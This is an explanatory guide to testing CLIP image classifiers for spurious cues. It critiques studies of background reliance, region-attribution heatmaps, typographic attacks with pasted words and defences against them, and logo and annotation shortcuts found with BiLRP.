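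### How the choice of photos affects the gap

Wang and colleagues chose the classes and backgrounds because one CLIP model did badly on them, which exaggerates that model's gap. If the model's true accuracy were 70% on every background and each group had 150 photos (the real groups average 159 and 132), two groups would still differ by more than 5 points, the cutoff for selection, about a third of the time by chance. An animal photographed against four or five backgrounds would pass that cutoff more often, because the selection compares its best background with its worst.

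In the table, the drop is 30.18 points for the model used for the selection and 24.20 for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. For ViT-B/16, the same change in training data changed the drop by only 0.94 points. Selection may therefore account for about five of the 30.18 points, which still leaves a large drop of about 25 points.

The researchers argue that they needed a CLIP model because they set out to find what CLIP has learned. They also point out that every other CLIP model they tested did worse on the hard photos, and they left ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M out of their comparisons of model size and data size. This is a good answer to the worry that the gap is specific to one model. But they tested all the models on the same photos. If the hard group for some animal happens to contain more awkward poses or poor lighting, every model will do worse on it, however much the model relies on the background.

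The defence is weaker for their claim that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. ImageNet models may have trouble with other animals or backgrounds that this selection would have left out. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about test sets built around the failures of ImageNet models. The ImageNet models' advantage is also fairly modest when the models compared are similarly accurate on the easy photos. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 85.38% to 70.28%, while an ImageNet ViT-B/16 fell from 84.97% to 74.98%. On the unusual backgrounds, the DataComp ViT-L/14 was only 1.6 points less accurate than ConvNeXt-L, the ImageNet model with the smallest drop, which fell from 89.12% to 81.47%. A fair comparison would need photos chosen without looking at either kind of model's mistakes.

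### Removing the background from the same photos

Even without the selection problem, real photos differ in more than their background. A vulture against the sky usually has its wings spread, whereas one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by branches. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models do worse than expected on pose and partial views, so these differences could account for some of the gap.

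Rubinstein and colleagues checked this by removing the background. Their method, OCCAM, uses a separate network to divide the photo into objects. It places each object on plain grey, crops the picture around it and enlarges the result. It then selects one cut-out and gives it to CLIP. If the background were the only reason for CounterAnimal's gap, CLIP should label the easy and hard animals about equally well once they are all on grey.

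The gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. It stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered dataset. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds contribute to CounterAnimal's difficulty but may not be the main reason for it.

OCCAM selected the cut-out to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the *correct* label, which would be unknown in practice. When it selected cut-outs without using the label, the gap for OpenAI's model was almost the same, at 8.8 points. A more serious problem is that the cut-outs change more than the background. Enlarging the animal may help CLIP, so the fall from 15.0 to 8.5 can't be attributed to the background alone. Bad outlines could also account for some of the remaining gap, because a brown animal on brown earth is harder to cut out cleanly than a bird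 against the sky. The split between background and other causes is therefore approximate, and heatmaps of the regions behind each score offer another way to estimate it.

Results from the same method suggest that backgrounds matter more in some other test sets. On Waterbirds, which has exact outlines of the birds, placing the birds on a grey background raised the worst-group accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 83.6% to 96.7%. On ImageNet-D, which has generated pictures of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 60.4% when the cut-out was selected without using the correct label. The same label-free procedure lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6% on ImageNet-9, which pastes objects from nine broad categories onto unrelated backgrounds. Selecting the wrong cut-out can lower accuracy by more than removing the background raises it.

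### Swapping backgrounds behind the same object

Someone testing a particular classifier can avoid many of these problems by showing it the same animal on two backgrounds. They can cut the animal out of its photo and paste it, at the same size, onto two new pictures, one with the usual background and one with an unusual one. Both versions then have the same pose, the same lighting on the animal and the same pasted edges. Comparing the original photo with a single pasted version would be a worse test, because the pasting itself might lower the score.

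Roder and Schweighofer have automated much of this work, although they use the resulting images for training. They trained a small network to find the object, using a few hundred photos with roughly marked outlines (287 for Waterbirds). A second network fills the hole where the object was, leaving a clean background for other objects. They acknowledge that the results can be unrealistic, since nothing checks whether an object makes sense in its new position. For a test, a person should look through the pictures and discard those that are physically impossible, such as a bear standing in mid-air.

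Pairs of pictures also make the result easier to interpret. Suppose CLIP labels 30 of 200 polar bears correctly only on snow and 6 correctly only on grass, and is either right on both backgrounds or wrong on both for the rest. The accuracy gap is (30 − 6)/200, or 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. Inspecting the 30 bears labeled correctly only on snow may show that they have something in common, such as a hidden face. The remaining pairs don't rule out the bear-or-snow rule described earlier. A test for that rule is to paste brown bears onto the same snow and count how many CLIP calls polar bears.

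## Measure which image regions carry the score

Swapping backgrounds tests a cue that someone already suspects, whereas region attribution covers every part of a photo, usually in a heatmap. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) describe a region attribution method for CLIP called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). They use it to argue that backgrounds cause fewer of CLIP's mistakes than CounterAnimal's accuracy gaps suggest.

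### Blocking one region at a time

CCI has five steps.

1. Take the image encoder's vector for each patch and sort the patches into groups with similar vectors (seven groups in the standard setting). In a photo of a duck on a lake, one group might cover the bird and another the water.
2. Block attention to one group. Attention normally mixes information from all the patches in proportions that come from a softmax. Setting a patch's attention score to minus infinity makes its proportion zero.
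3. Compute the image vector again, then its cosine with the label text.
4. Subtract the new cosine from the original one, and repeat for each group.
5. Divide each fall by the sum of all the falls, and colour the patches by the result.

If s is the original cosine and sₖ the cosine with group k blocked, the weight of group k is

wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

Here is an invented example with three groups and the label "duck".

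| Blocked region | Cosine with "duck" | Fall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | | |
| Bird | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Water | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Sky | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The water's weight of two thirds is its share of the total fall in the score, which is only 0.12, so it doesn't show that the water supplied two thirds of the score itself. Falls of 0.003, 0.008 and 0.001 would have given the same weights.

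The weights also apply to one label at a time, whereas CLIP picks a label by comparing several. Suppose "goose" scored 0.27 on the same photo and fell to 0.19 without the water. "Duck" would still be ahead by 0.03, so the water would have raised both scores without helping CLIP choose between them. A better guide to what decided the answer would be how much the gap between the top two labels shrinks when a region is removed.

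Blocking one region at a time can also make both cues look unimportant when either is enough, as in the bear-or-snow rule.

*Concept Regions Matter* leaves some doubt about where the blocking happens. Agarwal and colleagues describe it in every layer in the main text, but only in the last layer in the supplement, which saves time. By the last layer, the duck's patches already contain information from the water around them. Blocking the water's patches only then leaves this information in place, and the heatmap may attribute it to the duck.

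### Deletion and insertion curves

A heatmap is only useful if the regions it highlights affect the output. Researchers usually check this by altering pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them. In the deletion test, they replace the top 0.5% of pixels with random noise, have CLIP label the images again, and repeat this with the next 0.5%, for 100 rounds in total, until about half of each image is noise. If the heatmap found the regions that matter, accuracy should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank image and reveals pixels in the same order, so accuracy should rise quickly.

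The score is the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy across the steps. Suppose accuracy starts at 70%, falls to 20% halfway through the deletion and ends at 10%. With straight lines between these points, the deletion score is 0.30. If accuracy with another heatmap fell only to 50% halfway and 30% at the end, the score would be 0.50, which is worse.

Agarwal and colleagues compared CCI with several older methods on ImageNet, using OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The best older method was a gradient-based one from *Grad-ECLIP* (2025). The scores below are for heatmaps of the correct label.

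| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.3831 | 0.2492 |
| GAME | 0.3356 | 0.3611 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.2464 | 0.3838 |
| CCI | 0.1809 | 0.4175 |

CCI also did better than Grad-ECLIP at matching photos with captions on the COCO dataset. Its deletion score for finding the right image among the top five was 0.1056, compared with 0.2670 for Grad-ECLIP (lower is better).

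These results are good evidence that CCI ranks regions better than the other methods on average, but weaker evidence about any particular heatmap. The object probably matters a great deal in most photos, so a method that simply outlined it might also do well, but the comparison doesn't include one. Such a method would be wrong on the photos where CLIP relied on the water. Random noise is also a problem, as it was in the Salient ImageNet test.

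A heatmap can highlight the right object without being faithful. *Grad-ECLIP* distinguishes the two properties and reports that methods that locate objects well don't necessarily do well on deletion and insertion. A survey in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* measures how convincing heatmaps are to people, which is also different from faithfulness. Its 41 participants chose the heatmap that best highlighted the features of the class, and they preferred CCI's in 91.2% of comparisons.

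### A second look at CounterAnimal

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to sort CLIP's mistakes on CounterAnimal. For each mistake, they made a heatmap for the label CLIP wrongly chose. They used a separate network, GroundedSAM, to outline the foreground, then compared how much the heatmap overlapped with the foreground and with the background. They also asked GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes look alike, to identify confusions such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

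CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones. These error rates are three to five points higher than the CounterAnimal paper reports for this model, perhaps because the labels were worded differently. The figures for background-driven errors were 6.23% for easy photos and 7.26% for hard ones, though the wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether these are percentages of mistakes or of photos.

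The background figures are probably percentages of mistakes rather than of photos. In a workshop version, Agarwal and colleagues call the measure the fraction of background-driven errors, and on their poster they describe such errors as a small fraction of "overall prediction failures". The companion figure for look-alike confusions is 60.4%, which can't be a percentage of photos because CLIP got fewer than half of the photos wrong. The combined background figure of 6.7% doesn't help much in deciding between the two readings. Weighting the two groups by their number of mistakes gives 6.8%, and weighting them by their number of photos gives 6.7%, but a simple average also gives 6.7%.

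Fortunately, both readings lead to much the same conclusion about the accuracy gap.

| | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misclassified photos | 32.1% | 46.6% | 14.5 points |
| Background-driven, if 6.23% and 7.26% are shares of mistakes | 2.0% of photos | 3.4% of photos | 1.4 points |
| Background-driven, if they are shares of photos | 6.2% of photos | 7.3% of photos | 1.0 point |

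Background-driven mistakes account for about 10% of the gap on the first reading and 7% on the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of CLIP's failures on CounterAnimal have other causes, such as similar species, unusual poses and small animals.

That conclusion depends on how they sorted the mistakes. They prompted GroundedSAM to outline the named class along with any "foreground objects", so that other prominent things would count as foreground too. In one ImageNet photo, CLIP labelled a polar bear "bucket" because of a bucket in the picture, and this counts as a foreground-driven error. A bucket is still a spurious feature for "polar bear", so the figure for background-driven errors leaves out some mistakes that were based on the wrong evidence.

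The measure of overlap may also favour the foreground. It divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover, so the background scores lower because it is large. Suppose a bird covers 40 of 196 patches and the heatmap highlights 20, 8 on the bird and 12 on the background. The overlap with the bird is 8/52, or 0.15, and the overlap with the background is 12/164, or 0.07. If each error is attributed to the region with the larger overlap, this one counts as foreground-driven even though most of the highlighted area is background.

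### When the missing background causes the error

A heatmap that highlights the animal doesn't rule out the change of background as a cause of CLIP's error. CounterAnimal's hard photos show animals without their usual backgrounds, so CLIP may fail because a helpful cue is missing. A heatmap can't highlight a cue that isn't in the photo.

Suppose the contributions of the bird and its background simply add up, with these invented scores for a vulture:

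| | "Vulture" | "Kite" |
|---|---|---|
| From the bird | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Added by sky | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Total against the sky | **0.27** | 0.25 |
| Added by a tree | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total in a tree | 0.23 | **0.24** |

CLIP labels the vulture correctly against the sky but calls it a kite in the tree. The label changed because the sky was gone; the bird's contribution is the same in both photos. But in the second photo, 0.23 of the 0.24 score for "kite" comes from the bird, so the heatmap falls on the bird. Since vultures and kites look fairly alike, the method would probably classify this mistake as confusion between similar species.

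This may explain why CCI and background removal give such different results. When Rubinstein and colleagues used plain grey backgrounds and enlarged the animals, the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 shrank by over 40%. Counting heatmaps, on a smaller model, attributes at most 10% of the gap to the background. Removing the background removes both its help and its interference, so it comes closer to showing what caused the gap.

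The Waterbirds results call for similar caution. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that average background attention on the photos CLIP misclassified was 0.1639 with CCI and 0.0423 with an older method. It treats the higher figure as a sign that CCI is better at detecting reliance on the background. But if 0.1639 is a share of the heatmap's total weight, about five sixths of the weight was still on the bird in those photos.

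Even when the object did drive the label, a heatmap of this kind shows little about which of the object's features mattered. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, give the example of a heatmap that covers a whole dog but doesn't show whether CLIP used the snout, the ears or the body shape to identify the breed.

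### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a test set called COVAR to control the background more directly. They took 50 ImageNet photos from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture, and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track. This gave 33,000 images. They then varied the size, viewpoint, position and orientation of the objects, which brought the total to 396,000.

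Changing the background lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.78 when all 1,000 ImageNet labels were options. The paper gives no unit, but if these are percentage points, accuracy fell from about 76% to the reported 52.2%. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. CCI classed 15.6% of the mistakes as background-driven, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal.

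The drop is measured between untouched photos and edited ones, so it includes any effect of the editing. The 41 people in the survey rated the edited images 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the object, but this doesn't measure how natural the whole picture looks. COVAR's images allow a fairer comparison, such as between a zebra edited onto a savanna and the same zebra edited into a living room. Both have been through the editing model, so only the setting should differ. Averaging over all 20 backgrounds loses this contrast.

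Shrinking the object had a much larger effect on the background-driven share. It rose in all 18 models that the researchers tested, from between 14.0% and 36.0% of mistakes to between 28.4% and 50.7%. These are some of them:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Accuracy, small objects | Background-driven share of mistakes, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of mistakes, small objects |
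|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 28.3% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |

Mistakes also became more common, so the increase in background-driven mistakes is larger as a share of all images. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, they rose from about 7.5% of images to 25%. In one example, CLIP correctly labelled an African elephant on a railway track, but called it a freight car when the elephant was smaller in the image.

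A general loss of accuracy doesn't explain this. Changing the viewpoint lowered the same model's accuracy to 26.1%, almost as low as shrinking the object did, but only 16.8% of its mistakes were background-driven.

A more mundane explanation for part of the rise is that the objects became too small. The researchers shrank them by extending the picture around them, by a factor of up to eight. If that factor applies to each side, the whole original photo would be 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, with an area of about three patches. At that size, CCI could hardly give the object its own group, and CLIP would have little of the object left to recognise. The less extreme versions would be more informative about ordinary photos with small subjects.

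The comparisons between models are less clear than the general pattern. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated data, such as DataComp, and smaller patches both reduce reliance on the background. But the background drives 23.6% of the DataComp ViT-B/32's mistakes, against 14.0% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is slightly worse than its ViT-B/32 until the objects shrink. This percentage is also an awkward way to rank models, because it rises if a better model stops confusing similar species but makes as many background-driven mistakes as before.

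### Correct labels that came from the background

Counting mistakes caused by the background leaves out the photos that CLIP labelled correctly. CLIP correctly labelled 67.9% of CounterAnimal's easy photos. These photos show the animal in a favourable setting, so a shortcut that relies on the background would also give the right answer.

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a photo of a water ouzel, a small bird that lives beside streams. CLIP labels the photo correctly, but CCI's heatmap falls on the water around the bird. The photo therefore counts as a success in the accuracy figure and is not among the background-driven errors. This is a single heatmap, with the weaknesses described above, but the drop of more than 50 on new backgrounds also suggests that CLIP needs the setting to recognise this bird.

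The researchers also listed the labels that CLIP chose most often for each background in COVAR. On rocky shores these were "water ouzel" and "hermit crab". Both are among COVAR's 33 classes, so some of those labels were correct. The list for railway tracks is stronger evidence because it includes "bullet train" and "freight car". COVAR contains neither, so every one of those labels was wrong.

Wang and colleagues did examine correct labels, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested two OpenAI models and two other image–text models on four datasets, and divided the results into four groups according to whether the label was right and whether the evidence was valid. Let H be the heatmap's value at each pixel, and let M be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. As a formula, their rule that at least half of the heatmap's weight must fall on the object is

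Σ(H · M) / ΣH ≥ 0.5

The researchers report two measures:

- *Prediction trustworthiness* is the share of correct labels that had valid evidence.
- *Inference reliability* is the share of images with valid evidence that the model labelled correctly.

These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, used zero-shot:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Prediction trustworthiness | Inference reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
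| ImageNet | 63.30% | 87.05% | 66.33% |
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 84.22% | 62.99% | 85.58% |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.61% | 92.96% | 61.96% |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 54.94% | 29.38% | 68.05% |

CLIP was most accurate on Caltech-101, yet more than a third of its correct labels there failed the evidence test. On dogs, it was much less accurate, but only 7% of its correct labels failed. By this measure at least, high accuracy on a dataset was a poor indicator of where the evidence lay.

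The differences between datasets need some care, though, because M follows the outline of the object for Caltech-101 and the birds, but is a rectangular box that includes some background for ImageNet and the dogs. A uniform heatmap would also pass whenever the object or its box filled at least half of the picture, so some of the 93% for dogs may just reflect how much of the picture the dogs filled.

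The result also depends on the heatmap method. Wang and colleagues used the one listed as GAME in the deletion table above, where it scored 0.3356 against CCI's 0.1809. They treat the faithfulness of heatmaps as outside their study and cite earlier work in which this method did best. When they tried a different heatmap method on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, zero-shot trustworthiness on ImageNet fell from 89.39% to 74.79%. The model and its labels were the same, so the share of correct labels with valid evidence is uncertain by at least 14.6 points.

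### What fine-tuning did to the evidence

The comparison between training methods is more reliable because it held up under both heatmaps. Wang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with three alternatives, which were a linear classifier, further image–text training like CLIP's own, and standard fine-tuning. Averaged over all the models and datasets, accuracy rose from 53.74% for zero-shot to between 72.50% and 81.63% for the alternatives, while prediction trustworthiness fell from 71.26% to between 64.78% and 67.95%. The pattern was the same on ImageNet photos with added noise, frost and other corruption.

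Accuracy and the two measures are enough to work out the size of all four groups. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, as percentages of all images, they are:

| | Right label, valid evidence | Right label, invalid evidence | Wrong label, valid evidence | Wrong label, invalid evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.1 | 8.2 | 28.0 | 8.7 |
| Linear classifier | 61.9 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| Further image–text training | 58.9 | 13.5 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
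| Standard fine-tuning | 67.4 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 5.3 |

About half of the linear classifier's accuracy gain came from correct labels with invalid evidence. Standard fine-tuning did better, with about 12 of its 18 extra points coming from correct labels with valid evidence. Fine-tuning therefore made correct labels with valid evidence more common, even though trustworthiness, their share of all correct labels, fell.

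The table also shows that valid evidence in the heatmap is only weakly related to whether the label is correct. In zero-shot use, 87% of the correct labels had valid evidence, but so did 76% of the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues present the rise in inference reliability as a strength of fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model is more likely to be right when it focuses on the object. This is true, but it adds little to the accuracy figures, because inference reliability on ImageNet was only two or three points above accuracy for every method. Accuracy on images with *invalid* evidence rose even more, from 48% zero-shot to 69% with the linear classifier. The model may have learned new shortcuts, which is how the researchers explain the fall in trustworthiness, or the heatmaps may have missed the object.

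Trustworthiness rose rather than fell in 5 of the 24 combinations of two CLIP models, four datasets and three training methods. All five were on the bird dataset or Caltech-101. With standard fine-tuning, the ViT-B/32's trustworthiness on the bird dataset rose from 30.57% to 55.43%. The researchers attribute the exceptions to models that had learned very little about birds beforehand, but this doesn't fit CLIP, whose zero-shot accuracy on birds was already above 50%.

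In a smaller study with a similar result, *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations*, Agarwal (2023) compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier on photos of people at work, after covering their faces with black patches. The linear classifier's heatmaps put the most weight inside the patch in 20.45% of photos of women, against 12.50% for zero-shot CLIP. For photos of men, the figures were 29.41% and 21.17%. Agarwal also reports better deletion scores for zero-shot CLIP and concludes that its heatmaps are more faithful. That conclusion is harder to accept, because the zero-shot heatmaps were built from a cosine and the others from a probability, and these two kinds of score can fall at different rates regardless of how good the heatmap is.

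For someone checking their own classifier, heatmaps are probably most useful for choosing which correct labels to test further. The tester can take the correctly labelled photos with most of the weight on the background, replace each background, and count how many labels change. They should do the same for a random sample of the other correctly labelled photos, because the vulture example shows that a background can matter even when nearly all the weight is on the animal.

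## Test whether written words and logos stand in for the object

Photos often contain writing on shop signs, on packaging and in watermarks, and CLIP can read much of it. The model may therefore choose a label based mainly on a written word rather than the object, so writing needs a separate test.

### Why CLIP learns to read

Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name over a bakery's door or the title on a book cover. An image encoder that can read those words has a better chance of picking the true caption out of the batch, so contrastive training rewards reading as well as recognising objects. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted the name of a wrong class onto photos from 100 ImageNet classes. A linear classifier on the class token could identify the pasted word more than 99% of the time, for every size of OpenCLIP model they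 tested.

Text in an image can be good evidence for the label. A title identifies a book, and "POLICE" on the side of a van is reasonable evidence that it's a police van. But relying on text is a shortcut when the text only happens to accompany the class, like the watermark of a photographer who took many pictures of garbage trucks. As with a zebra's stripes, the tester has to decide for each class whether the text is good evidence or a shortcut.

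According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that attaching a handwritten label to an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named. Researchers now call this a typographic attack.

### How often the written word wins

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They made a second version of each of the 1,162 photos by painting over the writing in the colour of the note, and a third by adding the word back in a computer font. The note appears in all three versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the writing. Each model chose between two labels, the object and the written word.

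Across 99 zero-shot models, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and the computer font by 36. These are six of the models:

| Model | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.76% | 36.61% | 22.39% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.14% | 40.14% | 26.61% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.71% | 69.16% | 52.28% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.45% | 74.68% | 56.16% |
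| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.40% | 70.89% | 58.91% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two OpenAI models chose the handwritten word more often than the object.

The two-label setup makes the attack easier. A classifier for kitchen equipment wouldn't have "taxi" on its list, so the note could cause an error only by favouring some other wrong label. The figures in the table therefore measure how susceptible a model is to writing, not how many mistakes it would make in ordinary use. The setup also partly explains the near-perfect scores with the writing covered, since a clock is easy to tell from a taxi.

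Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a good substitute for handwriting, which makes it easier to test thousands of photos. Digital text is a somewhat harsher test, though. Models that scored above 90% with the writing covered chose the handwritten word over the object in an average of 359 photos. With a computer font, they chose the word in 341 of those photos and in 154 others.

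Resistance to misleading backgrounds doesn't carry over to written words. The ViT-L/14 models from OpenAI and LAION-2B had almost the same drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal, but on images with handwritten words they scored 40.14% and 62.53%, respectively. Smaller patches went with smaller drops on CounterAnimal, but they generally made models more vulnerable to handwritten words, perhaps because they make letters easier to read.

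Training data strongly affects how well a model classifies objects when written words are present. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained on different selections from a large web collection called CommonPool. The model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.72% with handwritten words. Another scored only 71.15% after training on image-caption pairs to which OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had given a high cosine similarity. Because OpenAI's model can recognise written words, that filter probably favours pictures that contain words from their own captions, which would train the new model to recognise them too. But a model can also be less affected by writing because it has learned less overall. Training on the larger of two DataComp sets gave 68.39%, against 80.10% for the smaller one, so a high score on this test doesn't necessarily mean the model is better.

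### Adding and removing text

Someone with their own classifier can run a similar test in four steps.

1. Choose a word that names another candidate label, or a logo that often appears with one class.
2. Make two copies of every test photo. Put a blank patch on one, and the same patch with the word or logo on the other.
3. Classify both copies with the same candidate labels.
4. Compare the accuracies, and count how many errors in each set go to the label that the word or logo suggests.

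The blank patch separates the effect of the writing from the effect of covering part of the picture. The error count matters because a logo can also turn wrong answers into right ones in photos of the class it usually accompanies. When that happens, the overall accuracy does not reflect some of the changed labels.

This test shows whether writing can override the object, but not how many of CLIP's correct labels on ordinary photos depended on writing, which matters more when judging a good score. To measure that, the tester can cover the writing already in the photos and count how many correct labels change. If CLIP labels 800 photos correctly, 100 of them contain writing, and covering the writing changes 24 of those labels, then 3% of the correct labels depended on the writing.

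### What the defences cost on ordinary photos

Defences against typographic attacks give some indirect evidence on the same question. Defense-Prefix, an older defence, adds a learned token to the label text and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Dyslexify finds and switches off attention heads (components of the image encoder) that carry information from written words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, also suppress heads but choose them without labelled images. One of their two methods looks for heads that respond to photos that share little besides writing.

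Their comparison gives zero-shot accuracy averaged over five OpenCLIP models. The last three columns are sets of real photos with misleading words.

| Method | Ordinary photos (ImageNet-100) | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads chosen by similarity of photos | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
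| Liu and colleagues, heads chosen by response to added text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

If CLIP had needed writing for many of its correct labels on ImageNet-100, weakening its ability to read should have lowered its accuracy by more than a point. Dyslexify's small loss is poor evidence that CLIP rarely needed writing, because the method stops adding heads once accuracy on ordinary photos has fallen by one point. The first of the two methods from Liu and colleagues has no such rule, so its average loss of 1.0 point is more informative. But none of the defences completely removes CLIP's ability to read, and newly correct labels can offset newly wrong ones.

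The largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 2.9 points, which is more than the average and more than the "up to 1%" reported in the abstract. Liu and colleagues reduced that loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on photos without text. This kept most of the gains on images with misleading words.

This kind of defence can also remove a useful ability to read text. Dyslexify lowered the ViT-L model's accuracy on a set of aircraft photos by 1.74 points, possibly because planes carry names and numbers. Hufe and colleagues recommend their modified models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

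### How BiLRP finds a shared logo

The tests above require someone to already suspect a particular word or logo. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) used a method called BiLRP to look for such cues without choosing them beforehand. The figures below come from the study's 2024 preprint.

BiLRP explains why a model gives two images similar vectors. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network and divides each value among the inputs that produced it. This yields the contribution of every image region to every coordinate of the image vector. If region i of one image contributes aᵢₖ to coordinate k, and region j of the other contributes bⱼₖ, then the pair of regions contributes

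Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ · bⱼₖ

to the dot product of the two vectors. Here is an invented example with two coordinates and two regions per photo. In photo A, the truck contributes (2, 0) and the logo (0, 3). In photo B, the truck contributes (1, 1) and the logo (0, 3). The vectors are then (2, 3) and (1, 4), and their dot product is 14.

| | Truck in B | Logo in B |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in A | 2 | 0 |
| Logo in A | 3 | 9 |

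The two logos account for 9 of the 14, so the photos are similar mainly because they share a logo, even though both show trucks.

### Garbage trucks and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to an OpenAI CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and found pairs of garbage-truck photos whose similarity depended on a logo in the lower left corner. They then added a similar logo to all 400 test photos from eight ImageNet truck classes, and the accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

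A net loss of 18 labels is fairly small, but the kind of error is stronger evidence. With the logo added, the classifier made 78 mistakes, and 43 of them (55.1%) were "garbage truck". That share was below 15% for the three comparison models, two trained on images without captions and one on ImageNet labels. The logo lowered these models' accuracy by no more than 0.6 points, so it can't have lowered CLIP's accuracy by hiding the trucks. Some of the 43 mistakes may have occurred without the logo too, so a tester should count "garbage truck" mistakes both before and after adding it.

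In photos of 16 kinds of fish, CLIP's similarities often depended on the faces of people holding the fish, but this had little visible effect on accuracy. CLIP scored 86.5% on all the fish photos, and 83.8% on photos with people after the classes were reweighted so that a person was no longer a clue to the species. The ImageNet-trained model fell by almost as much, from 86.2% to 84.2%, although its heatmaps focused on the fish. One of the models trained without captions fell much further, from 83.1% to 75.6%.

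### The X-ray classifier

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. They trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from a pre-pandemic hospital collection, which had no COVID-19 cases, and a public GitHub collection, which had all the positive cases and some negative ones.

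The classifier's class-balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It labelled every hospital X-ray correctly but misclassified 40% of the GitHub cases without COVID-19 as positive. BiLRP showed that the similarity between positive X-rays was based on written annotations in both images.

The score could look so good because of the make-up of the test set, which had 70 positive cases, 45 negative ones from the hospital and 25 negative ones from GitHub. A classifier that detected only the source would get all the positives and the 45 hospital cases right, for a class-balanced accuracy of 82%. The actual classifier scored less than seven points higher. It did use something besides the source, since it got 15 of the 25 negative GitHub cases right. With only 25 cases, though, its true false-positive rate on these cases could plausibly be from about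 20% to 60%.

The evidence that annotations caused the false positives comes from heatmaps and from the difference between the two sources. Erasing the annotations and running the classifier again would test this more directly.

The study shows that CLIP's embeddings make it easy for a trained classifier to use text and logos. Neither result measures how often zero-shot CLIP fails, because both the truck and the X-ray classifiers learned from labelled images.

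### Removing the text-sensitive feature maps

To repair the truck classifier, Kauffmann and colleagues modified CLIP's image encoder. In a network such as ResNet-50, each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. They removed the maps in an early layer that responded most to text, then measured accuracy again.

| Feature maps removed | Original truck photos | Logo on every photo |
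|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
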